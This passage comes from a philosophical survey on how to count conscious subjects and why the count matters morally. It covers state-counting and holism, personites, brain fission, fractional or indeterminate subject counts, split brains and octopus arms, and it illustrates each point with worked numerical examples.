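Roelofs and Sebo try to avoid both the unfairness to the friends and the preference for large people. They accept state-counting, so they count each experience only once, but they add that much of what makes an experience good or bad is its place in a larger mental life, a view they call holism. When two subjects share a sensation but little else, most of the badness lies in states that each has separately, and state-counting includes all of those states.

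On their view, if the twins share one taste of ketchup, the taste itself is neither good nor bad. It contributes to a pleasant experience for Krista and a separate, unpleasant one for Tatiana. Roelofs and Sebo suggest that the hammer blow works in the same way. The friends share the sensation in the hand, but each friend's suffering also involves the rest of that friend's mind.

Their view has a strong form and a weak form. On the strong form, a bare sensation has no value in itself and is bad only because it makes someone's total experience unpleasant. The friends then have two separate sufferings, so state-counting gives the same total as subject-counting. On the weak form, the shared sensation is somewhat bad in itself, but it also causes further bad states that the friends don't share. Each wants it to stop, remembers it later, fears it will happen again and worries about what it means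 for his plans.

Suppose that k subjects share a state that is s units bad, and that each also has separate states that are u units bad in total. Subject-counting gives k × (s + u), and state-counting gives s + k × u. The table applies both formulas to an episode in which each subject suffers 10 units. For simplicity, suppose that Ann has two loose cells, and so four candidates, and that Ben has three, and so eight.

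| Who suffers | Shared part | Separate part for each | Subject-counting | State-counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's four candidates | 10 | 0 | 40 | 10 |
| Ben's eight candidates | 10 | 0 | 80 | 10 |
| Two friends, no holism | 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Two friends, very weak holism | 9 | 1 | 20 | 11 |
| Two friends, moderate holism | 5 | 5 | 20 | 15 |
| Two friends, fairly strong holism | 2 | 8 | 20 | 18 |
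| Two friends, strong holism | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 |

With state-counting, Ann's headache and Ben's are equally bad, however many candidates they have. The friends' total is 20 minus the badness they share, so it exceeds the strangers' 12 units if the friends share less than 8. If they share 9, the doctor would still treat the strangers first. Holism therefore removes the unfairness only if it is reasonably strong. But the total falls gradually as the friends share more, without the sudden drop that a threshold for almost-identity produces.

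Holism also helps answer two objections to state-counting. Cutter asks whether it wouldn't be worse to make B feel an intense pain that A already feels, even if it were the very same pain. On the holist view it would be, because B's afternoon would now be ruined too. The other objection, which Javier-Castellanos takes from work by Richard Yetter Chappell, is that valuing pains instead of the beings who have them is a kind of fetishism, since pains are bad only because they are bad for someone. A holist can agree with much of this, because on her view a pain is bad mostly for what it does to a whole mind.

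Roelofs and Sebo support this view of unpleasantness with examples such as horror films, tragedies and exhausting climbs, where an ordinarily unpleasant feeling is part of something good that we want. But some pains seem bad on their own. Someone with a kidney stone doesn't need to think about his plans and relationships to know that something is wrong. Roelofs and Sebo answer that such a pain is too strong for the rest of the mind to keep it from making the total experience unpleasant, and that a person with enough meditative training might feel the same pain with indifference.

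That answer fits the cases but doesn't establish the view. Someone who thinks that pain is bad in itself can explain the meditator equally well by saying that training removes a bad part of the experience and leaves the sensation. Roelofs and Sebo recognise that scientific findings could count against their view. The philosophers Sam Clarke and Laurenz Casser have argued that a dedicated system in the brain produces pain as a sensation, largely independently of our other thoughts. This is compatible with holism about unpleasantness, since our attitudes could still make the sensation more or less bearable. But if researchers found that the unpleasantness itself came from a dedicated system, and two linked people shared that system, most of the badness could lie in the part they share.

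Holism is easier to accept for desires. Suppose the friends share a desire for a cigarette, but only one is trying to give up smoking. Satisfying the desire might be good for one and bad for the other, and we couldn't tell which without knowing what else each wants.

Roelofs and Sebo also argue that state-counting commits us to less. A subject-counter has to reject mental manyism to avoid favouring large people, and she has similar trouble with constitutive panpsychism, the view that the smallest parts of matter have simple experiences that combine to make up ours. If those parts shared in our pleasures, she would have to count every pleasure an enormous number of times. A state-counter can remain neutral about both theories. This is an advantage for someone who is undecided about them, but it won't persuade Simon or Segal, who take the same results as reasons to reject mental manyism.

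### What if the candidates don't share everything?

The table assumes that Ann's candidates share all of her headache. Roelofs and Sebo say that in cases like hers the shared part matters more than the rest, so we may treat her as a single subject for many practical purposes. A small separate part makes little difference to the total when there are two friends, but these small differences add up when there are a million candidates.

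Suppose again that Ann has twenty loose cells, and that each of her 1,048,576 candidates shares all but a millionth of a 10-unit headache with the others. If each leftover millionth is a separate state, the leftovers add up to about 10.5 units, and the headache is about 20.5 units bad. Ben has twice as many candidates, so his headache is about 31 units bad. The preference for Ben has returned, and it grows with the number of loose cells. With forty, the leftovers would add up to more than a million 10-unit headaches. For state-counting to treat Ann and Ben equally, their candidates must share everything that matters, or we need some reason not to add up the leftovers.

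Loose skin cells may not be a problem for the state-counter, because a cell on the forearm plays no part in producing the headache, so a candidate with the cell and a candidate without it can have exactly the same headache. But the boundary of the headache is also vague. Cutter considers the view that a pain is a complex brain event made up of many neural firings, chemical reactions and particle movements. For any such event, there is a slightly smaller one that leaves out a single particle's movement. If tiny differences can't decide whether a candidate is conscious, they presumably can't decide whether an event is a pain. There would then be a vast number of pains where we thought there was one, and a state-counter would have to count them all.

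Roelofs thinks this objection, which Simon also raises, is harmless because we can count experiences by overlap or almost-identity, just as we can count subjects. Pains that differ by one particle's movement count as one pain. This seems right about the word "pain", and the comparison with weight supports it, since nobody would weigh Ann's brain and then add the weight of her brain minus one atom. But state-counting then doesn't replace almost-identity, because we still need almost-identity to decide how many states there are. Anyone who thinks we must count sufferers strictly may say the same about their pains.

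Holism makes the difficulty worse. On its strong form, only the total experiences that sensations contribute to are good or bad. If two candidates had even slightly different total experiences, there would be two bearers of value in Ann's chair, each bad by the full 10 units. Roelofs and Sebo can say that the candidates' total experiences are identical, or nearly enough so to count once. But then the claim that Ann's headache counts once depends on how we count whole minds, which is what Segal and Roelofs disagreed about. State-counting does give the almost-identity reply a reason why overlap matters, which it lacked before, but someone who insists that each candidate has its own headache won't be persuaded.

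A more basic objection is that minds may not be able to overlap at all. Mørch (2025) observes that philosophers widely dismiss overlapping consciousness as counterintuitive but have made relatively few attempts to argue against it, which her draft, *Why Consciousness Can’t Overlap*, sets out to do. Some versions of integrated information theory, a scientific theory that identifies consciousness with a certain kind of integration in a physical system, also rule out overlap. On these versions, two minds connected closely enough to share an experience become one mind. The friends would never be two subjects with one pain, and Ann would never be a million subjects. We could then give up both subject-counting and state-counting, since no experience would have more than one subject.

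Roelofs and Sebo leave another case undecided. Two people each need an extremely painful operation, and a surgeon can fuse their minds during the operations so that there is only one stream of pain. If we count states, the fusion seems to halve the suffering without making the pain any milder. If we count subjects, it doesn't reduce the suffering at all. Holism doesn't help as it did with the friends, because while the two patients are fused they have no separate mental lives for the pain to affect. They will have separate memories of it afterwards, and those may be worth counting, but the pain itself would still count only once. A surgeon who accepted this would have a reason to fuse as many patients as she could, which many people would find hard to believe.

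State-counting also concerns experiences, while the kidney case concerns lives, so to apply it there we have to say what makes death bad. If death is bad because it prevents good experiences, and all the candidates would have shared those experiences, then the larger patient's death is no worse than the smaller patient's. But if the end of a conscious being is bad in itself, there is no single shared state to count once. Each candidate in the cluster comes to an end, and we can count only one of those endings if we count the beings themselves by almost-identity.

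## Do overlapping persons count separately when they share only part of a life?

The candidates in Ann's chair differ by a few skin cells, but what hurts one hurts them all, and they die at the same moment. If a person has parts spread out in time, as Lewis thought, there are also candidates that share Ann's body and thoughts today but began last year or will end tonight.

Philosophers disagree about how things last. On the perdurance view, which Lewis and Quine held, a person extends through time much as a road extends through space. Ann, for example, is the fusion of all her stages, which are her briefest temporal parts, from birth to death. On the rival view, endurance, she has no temporal parts and is wholly present at every moment of her life.

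If Ann is a fusion of stages, and any things at all compose something, then the stages from her tenth birthday to midnight tonight also compose something. That thing has a working brain and a long history, and it feels whatever Ann feels today. Mark Johnston calls such things personites in *Surviving Death, Again* (2024), and thinks morality is unworkable if they exist. Eric Olson independently raised a similar worry in 2010, and called them subpersons.

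Lewis would not call a personite a person. He took a person to be a maximal aggregate of suitably related stages, where the relation might be continuity of memory and character, or physical continuity. An aggregate is maximal if it is not part of any larger aggregate of stages related in the same way. A personite is not a person because it is part of something larger, which is the reason Sider gave about Martha without her finger.

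### The visit to the dentist

Suppose Ann can have a tooth drilled today, which would cause her 20 units of pain. If she doesn't, she will have 5 units of toothache on each of the next ten days. Having it drilled seems obviously sensible for Ann, but a being that overlaps with her today and stops existing tonight would feel the pain of the drilling and get none of the benefit.

| Who | Pain today | Toothache avoided | Result |
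|---|---|---|---|
| A personite that ends tonight | 20 | 0 | 20 worse off |
| A personite that ends in three days | 20 | 15 | 5 worse off |
| Ann | 20 | 50 | 30 better off |
| A personite that begins tomorrow and lasts as long as Ann | 0 | 50 | 50 better off |

The personite that ends tonight bears the pain and gets none of the benefit. It agreed to the visit, since it thinks whatever Ann thinks, but only because it wrongly expected to exist next week. Harold Noonan, in *Are Personites a Problem for Endurantists?*, lists other ordinary choices that become questionable in the same way. Learning a difficult language before a trip abroad imposes work on personites that will end before the trip. A child who complains that homework is unfair has a point, and a strict diet might be unfair for an obese dog in the same way. Punishment is affected too, because imprisoning a thief also imprisons personites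 that began after the theft.

These results depend on personites mattering morally. The argument that they do has three premises: persons have moral status, exact duplicates have the same moral status, and every personite is a duplicate of some possible person. The personite that ends tonight is just like a woman whose life ended tonight, and her pain would clearly matter. The second premise excludes Lewis's point about maximality. It rests on the idea that a sentient being cannot lose its moral status because of how it is related to another, which Noonan calls the intrinsicality of moral status in *Personal Identity and Morality*.

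Subject-counting, which values a shared experience once for each being that has it, makes the problem worse. If time comes in smallest units, a longer life contains more personites, so subject-counting gives us more reason to help someone with a long life than someone with a short one. If time is continuous, every life contains infinitely many personites, so helping one person benefits as many beings as helping a million. State-counting avoids both results because it values a shared experience only once. It weighs 20 units of pain against 50 units of relief, however many beings share them.

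Johnston recognises this way out. According to Noonan, he suggests that believers in personites may have no refuge except a primitive hedonism that treats suffering like mass, which does not add up when things coincide. He thinks this reduces persons to mere containers for good and bad experiences. The objection has some force, because counting states corrects the total but does not answer the complaint that a personite gets nothing in return for its suffering. Most of us think it would be wrong to inflict 20 units of pain on Ben without his consent to spare Ann 50, even though this would reduce the total pain, because Ben would get nothing in return. The personite that ends tonight also gets nothing in return.

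### Can we do without personites?

Johnston concludes that personites don't exist, and that we should reject any theory of persons that implies they do. The most natural alternative is endurance, on which Ann has no temporal parts, so there is no fusion of her stages up to midnight. But Johnston thinks believers in endurance can avoid personites only by giving up naturalism, which roughly means rejecting souls and the supernatural. Noonan disagrees, and answers two arguments for Johnston's claim.

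One argument concerns essences, the features a thing could not exist without. Suppose that for any selection of a thing's features, something coincides with it that has exactly those features as its essence. While Socrates was musical, there would then have been a musical man in the same place, with the same thoughts, who ceased to exist when Socrates gave up music. Noonan replies that this principle is controversial and that naturalism does not require it, since a naturalist need not believe in essences at all.

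The other argument is about language. A community could have a word for a person with stricter conditions for survival than ours, so that a large enough change of character ended one "person" and began another. They would not be mistaken about the facts. Johnston infers that the shorter-lived things they talk about exist, and these are personites by our standards.

Noonan answers with the example of "the Grote Professor", the title of a chair in London, which a community could use as the name of a single lasting thing. This professor would have been Canadian from 1988 to 1998 and British later, and would not have existed between 1982 and 1988. People could use the title this way without confusion, but it wouldn't follow that an extra thinker, with gaps in its existence, shares a body with whoever holds the chair. The title might refer to a list that pairs each holder with a period, and lists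 don't think. So a stricter concept of a person may be usable even if no conscious being fits it.

Noonan also says that Johnston's arguments don't affect the position of Sydney Shoemaker, a materialist who rejected temporal parts but still explained our survival through continuity. The reply is convincing, but it helps only those who can accept endurance. Noonan himself says that perhaps the strongest consideration in favour of perdurance is the need to make sense of people who divide or merge.

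Johnston now holds that each of us is an embodied will, a conscious agent who has a body without being identical to it. He denies that this makes us separate souls. Ann continues to exist because her individual will persists, and its persistence is a further fact beyond any bodily or psychological continuity. Her will is also the basis of her moral status, so personites have no status of their own if they lack wills. But a personite would seem to deliberate and choose exactly as Ann does, so the view works only if a will isn't made up of shorter-lived episodes of willing. Johnston accepts this, since he denies that our survival consists in connections between such episodes.

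### Other replies

Someone who accepts personites can instead reinterpret the moral principles. *Johnston's Puzzle about Personites*, a comment on an early draft of Johnston's work, suggests that when ethics speaks of the same individual or a distinct individual, a believer in temporal parts should understand this in terms of co-personality rather than strict identity. Co-personality holds between things that belong to the life of one person. Drilling Ann's tooth would then not sacrifice one individual for another, because the personite and the later relief belong to the same life.

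The co-personality reply resembles Roelofs's proposal to count sufferers by almost-identity, and the same argument about where our moral beliefs come from would support it. But almost-identity covers only personites that share nearly all of Ann's life, such as one that lacks her last hour, and not one that lasts for forty of her eighty years. The reply therefore needs its own explanation of why a personite's belonging to Ann's life makes up for its missing the benefit.

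Another reply is that a person is a momentary stage. Sider and Hawley have defended this view, on which "Ann" refers to her present stage. "Ann will feel better tomorrow" is true because a stage suitably related to this one will feel better tomorrow. Alex Kaiserman argues that stage theorists have no personite problem, even though they agree that personites exist. Personites last for years, so if persons are momentary, no personite is a duplicate of any possible person, and the argument for personites' moral status fails.

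Stage theory can face a similar complaint, because today's stage feels the drill and is gone before the relief arrives. Stage theorists answer that today's stage will benefit tomorrow because it is suitably related to a stage that benefits then. But we could have used a stricter relation, on which nothing tomorrow counts as Ann, so they still need to explain why the looser one determines what compensates her. If they answer that the looser relation is the one that matters to people, believers in temporal parts can say the same about whole lives. Stage theory has a clearer advantage in cases of division, because it implies that only one person is present before the division.

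### The person who will divide

Suppose surgeons move each half of Manuel's brain into a new body, and both patients wake with his memories and character. They have equally good claims to be Manuel. But they are two people, so they can't both be identical to him.

Lewis argued in *Survival and Identity* (1976) that there were two persons all along. They share every stage until the operation and none afterwards. Each is a maximal aggregate of related stages, so each is a person. According to Lewis, we still say that one person is in the room before the operation because we count by what he called identity at a time. Two persons are identical at a time if they have exactly the same stage then.

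Persons may also overlap without surgery. David Braddon-Mitchell and Caroline West think that what counts as survival depends partly on people's own practices. If a traveller who regards teletransportation as a kind of death changes her mind and steps into the machine, then on their view two persons shared her body, and one dies while the other survives.

Johnston argues against Lewis that the number of people in the room now should depend only on facts up to now. On Lewis's view, if Manuel cancels his operation, he was one person throughout. Lewis could reply that whether a stretch of tarmac carries one road or two also depends on what happens further along. This dependence is harmless for roads, but it is a problem for persons if their number affects how much someone's pain matters today.

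*Utility Monsters for the Fission Age* (Briggs and Nolan 2015) shows how much the answer could matter. Six people are about to share a cherry pie. The first sixth is worth 32 units of enjoyment to anyone, and each further sixth is worth half as much as the one before, so a whole pie is worth 63. Equal shares seem best until one of the six announces that next week doctors will divide him into a hundred people. On Lewis's account, a hundred persons are already sitting in his chair. If he gets the whole pie instead of an equal share, the other five lose 160 units between them, and his hundred gain 3,100. Average enjoyment also rises, from 32 units to 60. So anyone who counts by persons and wants to maximise either the total or the average should give him the pie. This doesn't depend on what the hundred enjoy after the division, when they may have forgotten the pie.

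Their other example is a machine that divides dying patients and leaves the resulting people in chronic pain. Suppose a patient's life up to now has been worth 100 units and her last week would be worth 2. If she is divided, each successor's last week will be worth −40. If we count by persons, division gives two lives worth 60 each, a total of 120, while not dividing her gives one life worth 102. So the doctors ought to divide her, and to go on dividing her successors as long as the total keeps rising. Yet every person would have been better off if nobody had used the machine.

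### Counting stages instead

Briggs and Nolan object to defending the six equal shares by counting persons by identity at a time, which gives only six people at the table. They reply that this method measures only how much welfare there is at a given moment, while someone who wants to do the most good cares about the world as a whole. They suggest measuring the welfare of stages and adding it up across time. The hundred persons share one stage while they eat, so the pie counts once. In the machine case, the shared past counts once and the two last weeks count separately. This gives 100 − 80 = 20 against 102, so the doctors should leave the patient alone.

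This is a form of state-counting, and it has a well-known difficulty. David Velleman compares a life that rises from a wretched childhood to a contented old age with one that runs in the opposite direction. Even if the two lives contain equally good moments, he thinks the one that improves is better. If so, a life's value isn't the sum of the values of its stages. Briggs and Nolan offer two answers. We may be imagining the improving life as happier than the description allows, or a stage's welfare may depend partly on the stages related to it, so that a bad year is less bad when it leads to something worthwhile.

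Javier-Castellanos argues against the idea that sharing solves the problem. He supposes that Manuel and Jimena have equally painful migraines and that you have one painkiller. Manuel's coming operation seems to give you no more reason to help him than her. Javier-Castellanos stipulates that both will lose their memories of the evening, since otherwise two people would later remember Manuel's pain and only one would remember Jimena's. Defenders of Lewis can say that Lefty and Righty share a single pain, so the painkiller would relieve no more pain in Manuel than in Jimena. Javier-Castellanos argues that this reply fails, partly by appeal to the Hogan twins.

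The twins differ from Manuel because each has a mental life of her own, whereas Lefty and Righty share everything before the operation. The holism of Roelofs and Sebo therefore allows us to count the twins as two and Manuel as one. But a different example supports Javier-Castellanos. Suppose a drug would relieve 10 units of Manuel's migraine today and cause 6 units of pain to each of the two men after the operation. Lefty and Righty would each be 4 units better off with the drug. If we add up stages, the drug does 10 units of good and 12 of harm, so we should withhold it, although both men would gain. A stage-counter can object that crediting the relief to both men counts it twice, but she has to explain why we should refuse something that is better for everyone.

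In *Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics*, Noonan defends Lewis's account against Jacob Ross, who argues that nobody can accommodate division without giving up basic intuitions of everyday ethics. Javier-Castellanos prefers to replace Lewis's account with Sider's stage theory, on which, complications aside, Manuel is one person today.

### One present, different futures

The candidates that differ by a skin cell would all rank Ann's options in the same way, so how we count them affects only how much weight they have against Ben. But what is good for Lefty may be bad for Righty. If Manuel divides at thirty and both men live to seventy, they share 30 years and then live 40 years each separately, an overlap of 30 out of 110, or about 0.27. So counting by almost-identity over whole lives gives two.

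The same conflict can arise without surgery. Lewis imagined a Methuselah who lives for 969 years and changes so steadily that after 137 years nothing is left of his earlier character. If stages belong to one person only when they are within 137 years of each other, every 137-year stretch of his life is a separate person. Briggs and Nolan ask whether to bring him a cake on his 300th birthday that will give 10 units of pleasure that night and 20 units of indigestion in the morning. Persons who end at midnight get only the pleasure, and persons who begin after midnight get only the indigestion. This is the dentist's visit in reverse, except that the losers are full persons rather than personites, so discounting shorter-lived parts of a person doesn't help.

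Adding up stages gives a clear answer in the indigestion case, since 20 units of harm outweigh 10 of pleasure, but it doesn't tell us what we owe to the persons who suffer for a party they never attended. Manuel's case raises the same question about money. Suppose that before the operation he can settle his savings on only one of the two future men. Whatever Lefty gains, Righty loses, and after the operation they will share no experiences, so subject-counting and state-counting both treat them as two. But if Manuel says today, "I hope it goes to me", both men are equally the speaker. Someone managing his money has to balance two people's interests without being able to consult either of them alone.

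## Must the number of subjects be a whole number?

The answers to "How many?" have so far ranged from none to over a million, but they have all been whole numbers. Ann's chair holds one person or 1,048,576, and Manuel is one man or two. In *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) argue that whole-number totals may be an accident of vertebrate biology. Another being might amount to 7/8 of a subject, or there might be no fact of the matter about whether it is one subject or seventeen.

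Schwitzgebel and Nelson use "conscious subject" in a narrower sense than "person". When Marcel sips tea with madeleine crumbs in it and remembers his days in Combray, he experiences the warmth, the taste and the memory together. Philosophers call this togetherness phenomenal unity. A subject, on this definition, is a bundle of experiences that are all unified with one another and with nothing else. Ann's million candidates are then one subject if they share a single set of experiences, and a million if each has its own set, so the definition doesn't settle the dispute between Roelofs and Segal. Schwitzgebel and Nelson choose it because it makes their task hardest. We can easily believe that two bodies overlap, but an experience seems either to be unified with mine or not.

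### Between no subject and one

A fertilised egg develops by tiny steps into a newborn child. A radical panpsychist can say that there was a subject all along, and a radical eliminativist can say that there never is one. Everyone else has to accept either that the number of subjects switches from zero to one at some exact nanosecond, or that for a period it is neither clearly zero nor clearly one.

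Schwitzgebel and Nelson think a sudden switch is implausible because the processes that scientists associate with consciousness come in degrees. According to global workspace theory, for example, information is conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely enough for many other processes to use. It is hard to believe that a broadcast reaching 85 per cent of those processes produces no subject while one reaching slightly more produces a whole subject. Anyone who insists on a switch must also say that every possible series of this kind contains a switch, since a single gradual series would refute the claim that subjects must come in whole numbers.

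This argument is strongest against physicalists. Schwitzgebel and Nelson mean it to cover property dualists too, but a property dualist can use Cutter's distinction between causing and constituting. If brains produce experience according to a law of nature, a microscopic difference in the brain might cause a huge difference in experience. Schwitzgebel and Nelson point out that even when water freezes or a beam snaps, close inspection reveals intermediate states. That makes a perfectly sharp law surprising, though it doesn't rule one out.

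Most people resist because they try to imagine the halfway stage. If we take away Marcel's warmth and taste, he is still a whole subject with one experience, not a third of a subject. If the memory then dims to a vague glow, he is still having an experience, and when the glow goes there is nothing. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that this exercise contradicts itself, because we are trying to imagine the one definite way it feels to be something that doesn't feel any one definite way. Failing at that is no more informative than failing to imagine seeing a square circle. They coin the word "mizzy" for these borderline states, and suggest that creatures who often passed through them might recall them by equally mizzy acts of imagination.

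The reply answers the appeal to imagination, but it doesn't show that mizzy states are possible. It also doesn't affect Simon's test, because we can explain what makes a case borderline without imagining it from the inside.

### Between one subject and several

Schwitzgebel and Nelson borrow their other series from Roelofs. In it, surgeons join two conscious brains one neural connection at a time until there is a single unified subject. Roelofs, who holds that every collection of concrete things is a subject, can say that the number of subjects never changes. Anyone else must say that either one extra connection turns two subjects into one or there are stages in between.

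In one possible intermediate stage, two experiences are only partly unified, so that Marcel feels the warmth and the taste neither quite together nor quite apart. In another, unity isn't transitive, so experience A might be unified with B, and B with C, although A isn't unified with C.

Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Conscious Subjects Needn't Be Determinately Countable*, models this with Daniel Dennett's idea that a mental process is conscious if it is "famous", meaning that it influences enough other processes. Suppose there are two million processes. Those numbered 1 to 1,050,000 form one circle of fame and those numbered 950,001 to 2,000,000 form another, so 100,000 processes belong to both. The taste of a cookie becomes famous in the first circle, the sight of an airplane in the second, and the sound of a bell in both. Someone tastes the cookie while hearing the bell, and someone hears the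 bell while seeing the airplane, but nobody has the taste together with the sight. We can still say that two subjects share the experience of the bell.

A small change in the wiring makes that answer hard to defend. Suppose each process responds to any other within a million of its own number. If every distinct circle of processes is a subject, there are now almost two million subjects, although the system needs only about one and a half times as many connections as two separate subjects would. Neighbouring circles differ by a single process, while the first and last share only two. Almost-identity failed for a similar row of shifted objects, but here the row consists of fields of experience. Schwitzgebel thinks no simple number describes this case.

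The same trouble arises with only two fields. Imagine two aliens who each have a million private experiences and share only the faint sound of a distant motor. They are surely two subjects. Now imagine that they share a million experiences, and the only difference is that one field includes a green dot and the other a red dot. Schwitzgebel and Nelson think we should call this one very slightly disunified subject. If the first case gradually becomes the second, some stage in the middle will be neither clearly one subject nor clearly two.

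Someone could insist that there are two fields throughout, just as two sets that share all but a few of their members are still two sets. Schwitzgebel and Nelson accept that one can count this way, but object that the aliens with the dots would act, and seem to themselves, almost exactly like a single subject. So we again have to choose between strict counting and almost-identity, and neither is fully satisfactory.

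Barry Dainton and Tim Bayne object that we can't imagine having experiences A and B together, and B and C together, but not A and C together. Schwitzgebel and Nelson again reply that the objector is trying to unify all three experiences in a single act of imagination, which the case rules out. An octopus-like Marcel whose imagination was spread over several arms might be able to imagine the case. Roelofs has separately defended the possibility that experiences of different subjects are unified, and concludes in a 2016 article that this probably requires the subjects to overlap.

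### What could make subjects discrete?

One argument for whole numbers relies on theory rather than imagination. It assumes that reality contains no vagueness at its most basic level and that phenomenal unity belongs to that level. If so, no two experiences can be vaguely unified. Dennett would have denied that unity is basic, as would most physicalists. Even if both assumptions are true, they exclude only vagueness, and unity could still have an exact degree between none and full.

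Integrated information theory always gives a whole number of subjects. The drawback is that a tiny structural difference can change that number enormously. Schwitzgebel wrote in 2024 that global workspace theory is also committed to whole numbers, because its supporters speak of "the" workspace, one per conscious animal. In 2025 he and Nelson considered partial and overlapping workspaces and found nothing in the theory that rules them out.

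Supporters of the theory claim that a process in the brain either has only local effects or suddenly spreads everywhere, and they call this sudden spread ignition. Schwitzgebel regards the claim as defensible but not decisively established. If it is true, it explains why partial cases are rare in humans, but it gives no reason to think that a differently organised brain would work the same way.

### How much experience does a partly duplicated mind have?

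Schwitzgebel and Nelson admit that it isn't obvious what could make something 0.8 of a subject rather than some other fraction. Bostrom's *Quantity of experience* (2006) describes a case where there might be an answer. He begins by arguing that two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences, not one. If there were only one, copying a brain in severe pain would do no harm, since the copy would add no pain to the world. It would also follow that if the universe is infinite, as he thinks likely, nothing we did could ever cause any pain, because every possible human brain state probably occurs somewhere. This argument supports the state-counter's verdict on the strangers with indistinguishable headaches.

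Bostrom then asks when one experience becomes two. He assumes that a computer running a suitable program would be conscious, and imagines slicing all its copper wires lengthwise. Drawing an imaginary plane down the middle of each wire changes nothing, and neither does separating the halves if they are already insulated from each other. So the duplication must occur when the insulation goes in, because from then on each half could respond differently if it received a different input.

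If engineers insulate one component at a time, larger and larger fragments of the experience come to exist twice, but each fragment is either duplicated or not. The outcome is stranger if they put a thin, leaky insulator everywhere at once, because the halves are then independent only to a degree, and this affects the whole experience equally.

A single unreliable computer raises the same problem. Suppose each of its components gives the right output only 99 per cent of the time. A run of 1,000 steps would go perfectly by luck about once in 23,000 attempts. If the components were perfectly reliable, the program would have run and produced its experience, but if their outputs were pure chance, the signals would have matched the program's only by coincidence and nothing would have run. Bostrom thinks there can't be an exact degree of unreliability at which the whole experience vanishes, and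 that the experience can't disappear piece by piece either, since all its parts are equally affected. He concludes that its quantity declines while its quality stays the same, so a lucky run might contain 0.85 of a mind.

He uses this against David Chalmers's argument that replacing someone's neurons with silicon chips, one by one, would preserve their experience. Chalmers thought it very implausible that the experience could fade without the subject noticing. But if only the quantity of experience fades, red looks the same as before, so the subject has nothing to notice.

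Bostrom's lucky runs matter only if consciousness depends on what a system's parts would have done in other circumstances. Builes and Hare assumed the opposite, that only how a thing actually is makes a difference, and someone who agrees with them can say that a lucky run contains one complete experience. It is also unclear what we gain by reducing the quantity of a pain from 1 to 0.3. Bostrom answers that there is less pain in the same sense as when one subject has it instead of two. But when one of two sufferers recovers, somebody feels better, whereas nobody feels any different when a pain loses quantity without changing in quality.

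### Indeterminate or fractional?

A count of one half differs from a count that is indeterminate between zero and one. If a workspace of size 1,000 makes no subject and one of size 2,000 makes a whole subject, a workspace of size 1,500 might make exactly half a subject. Or it might be indeterminate whether it makes a subject, in which case no exact fraction would be the correct count. Philosophers who argue that consciousness can't be vague, such as Simon, object to the indeterminate count, but it isn't clear that their arguments apply to an exact fraction.

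The difference matters to a doctor with one painkiller. Suppose a creature with this intermediate workspace has a pain of 10 units and an ordinary patient has a pain of 6.

| Number of subjects in the creature | Weight of its pain | Whom to treat |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one | 10 | the creature |
| Exactly one half | 5 | the patient |
| Indeterminate between zero and one | 0 on some precisifications, 10 on others | indeterminate |

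The doctor can't simply enter 0.5 in the last row and treat the patient. That would be averaging two possible outcomes, as she could for a coin toss, but she isn't unsure of a fact that might turn out either way. Schwitzgebel and Nelson say that a number such as 0.9 could record how close an indeterminate case comes to being clearly one subject, but it would look like a fraction of a subject, which it isn't. They also warn against averaging larger counts, because if a network of 201 linked machines fell somewhere between one subject and 201, calling it 101 would make it sound like 101 ordinary people.

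Bostrom allows that his intermediate cases might be indeterminate, but suggests that we could then refine our concept of a mind to include fractions. Because we would be choosing this refinement, a doctor who used it to decide whom to treat would need a moral reason for adopting it.

### Two subjects in a split brain?

Gottlieb and Fischer (2024), in *Counting subjects*, assume that there is always an objective answer to how many subjects an animal contains, and ask how we could discover it. They want to know whether some species normally have more than one subject per body, in which case an ethics that counts each animal once would leave subjects out. They start from the split-brain operation that Unger discussed. If an experimenter shows different things to the left and right of the visual field, patients can say what is on the right and draw what is on the left, but not the other way round.

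The argument that Gottlieb and Fischer call the duplication strategy assumes that if something is enough to produce experience, so is an exact internal duplicate of it. People who have lost an entire hemisphere are conscious, and a split-brain patient minus either hemisphere is just like such a person. Each of these two systems is therefore enough to produce experience. The strategy also assumes that two experiences belong to one subject only if they are unified, and that they are unified only if the patient can use their contents together in speech, reasoning and action. She can't combine visual information from the two hemispheres, so the strategy concludes that there are two subjects.

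Gottlieb and Fischer take this argument from Elizabeth Schechter's 2018 book, *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains*. Schechter nevertheless holds that a split-brain patient is one person, and defends this by pointing to what remains unified in the patient's self-awareness. So even someone who counts two subjects has to decide separately how many persons there are.

The appeal to duplicates doesn't by itself show that a split-brain patient is at least two subjects. Ann has never had the operation, but all of her except one hemisphere is also much like someone who has lost that hemisphere. If duplication were enough, she too would be at least two subjects. The strategy avoids this result because Ann can combine what her two hemispheres see. It therefore assumes that experiences are unified only if their contents can be used together. Bayne and Chalmers have suggested that split-brain patients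 have unified experiences whose contents they can't use together. If they are right, the patient is only one subject.

### Nine subjects in an octopus?

About 350 million of an octopus's 500 million neurons are in its arms, which has led some philosophers to wonder whether the animal contains nine subjects, one for the central brain and one for each arm. The duplication strategy can't help answer this question, because an octopus arm isn't a duplicate of anything we already know to be conscious.

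Gottlieb and Fischer's alternative, the mind-first strategy, is to count minds before asking which of them are conscious. It requires a theory of what makes a process mental, a rule for telling one mind from two, and a test for consciousness. Sidney Carls-Diamante counts a system as a separate mind if it can do its job independently. An octopus's arms work out the details of their own movements, even after amputation. But we can infer little about an intact animal from what a severed arm can do, just as the effects of cutting Ann's brain in two would not show that she is two subjects now.

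Schechter offers a rule that doesn't rely on amputation. States of a single mind affect one another directly, while separate minds influence each other only through what they do and perceive. The octopus looks more like one mind by this rule. Tamar Gutnick and colleagues found that octopuses can use what they see to steer a single arm through a maze, although only the central brain has the visual information.

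Even if the arms were separate minds, they might not be conscious ones. A severed arm flinches from a pinprick, but so do the legs of people with spinal injuries who feel nothing below the injury. Robyn Crook injected acetic acid into octopus arms and argued that the central brain, not the arm, processes the harmful signal. Gottlieb and Fischer find no evidence that each arm has its own global workspace. They also find no evidence that an arm can quickly learn to reverse an association, an ability that some researchers treat as a sign of consciousness in whole animals. They conclude that the mind-first strategy could in principle show that an octopus contains several subjects, but that the evidence so far doesn't.

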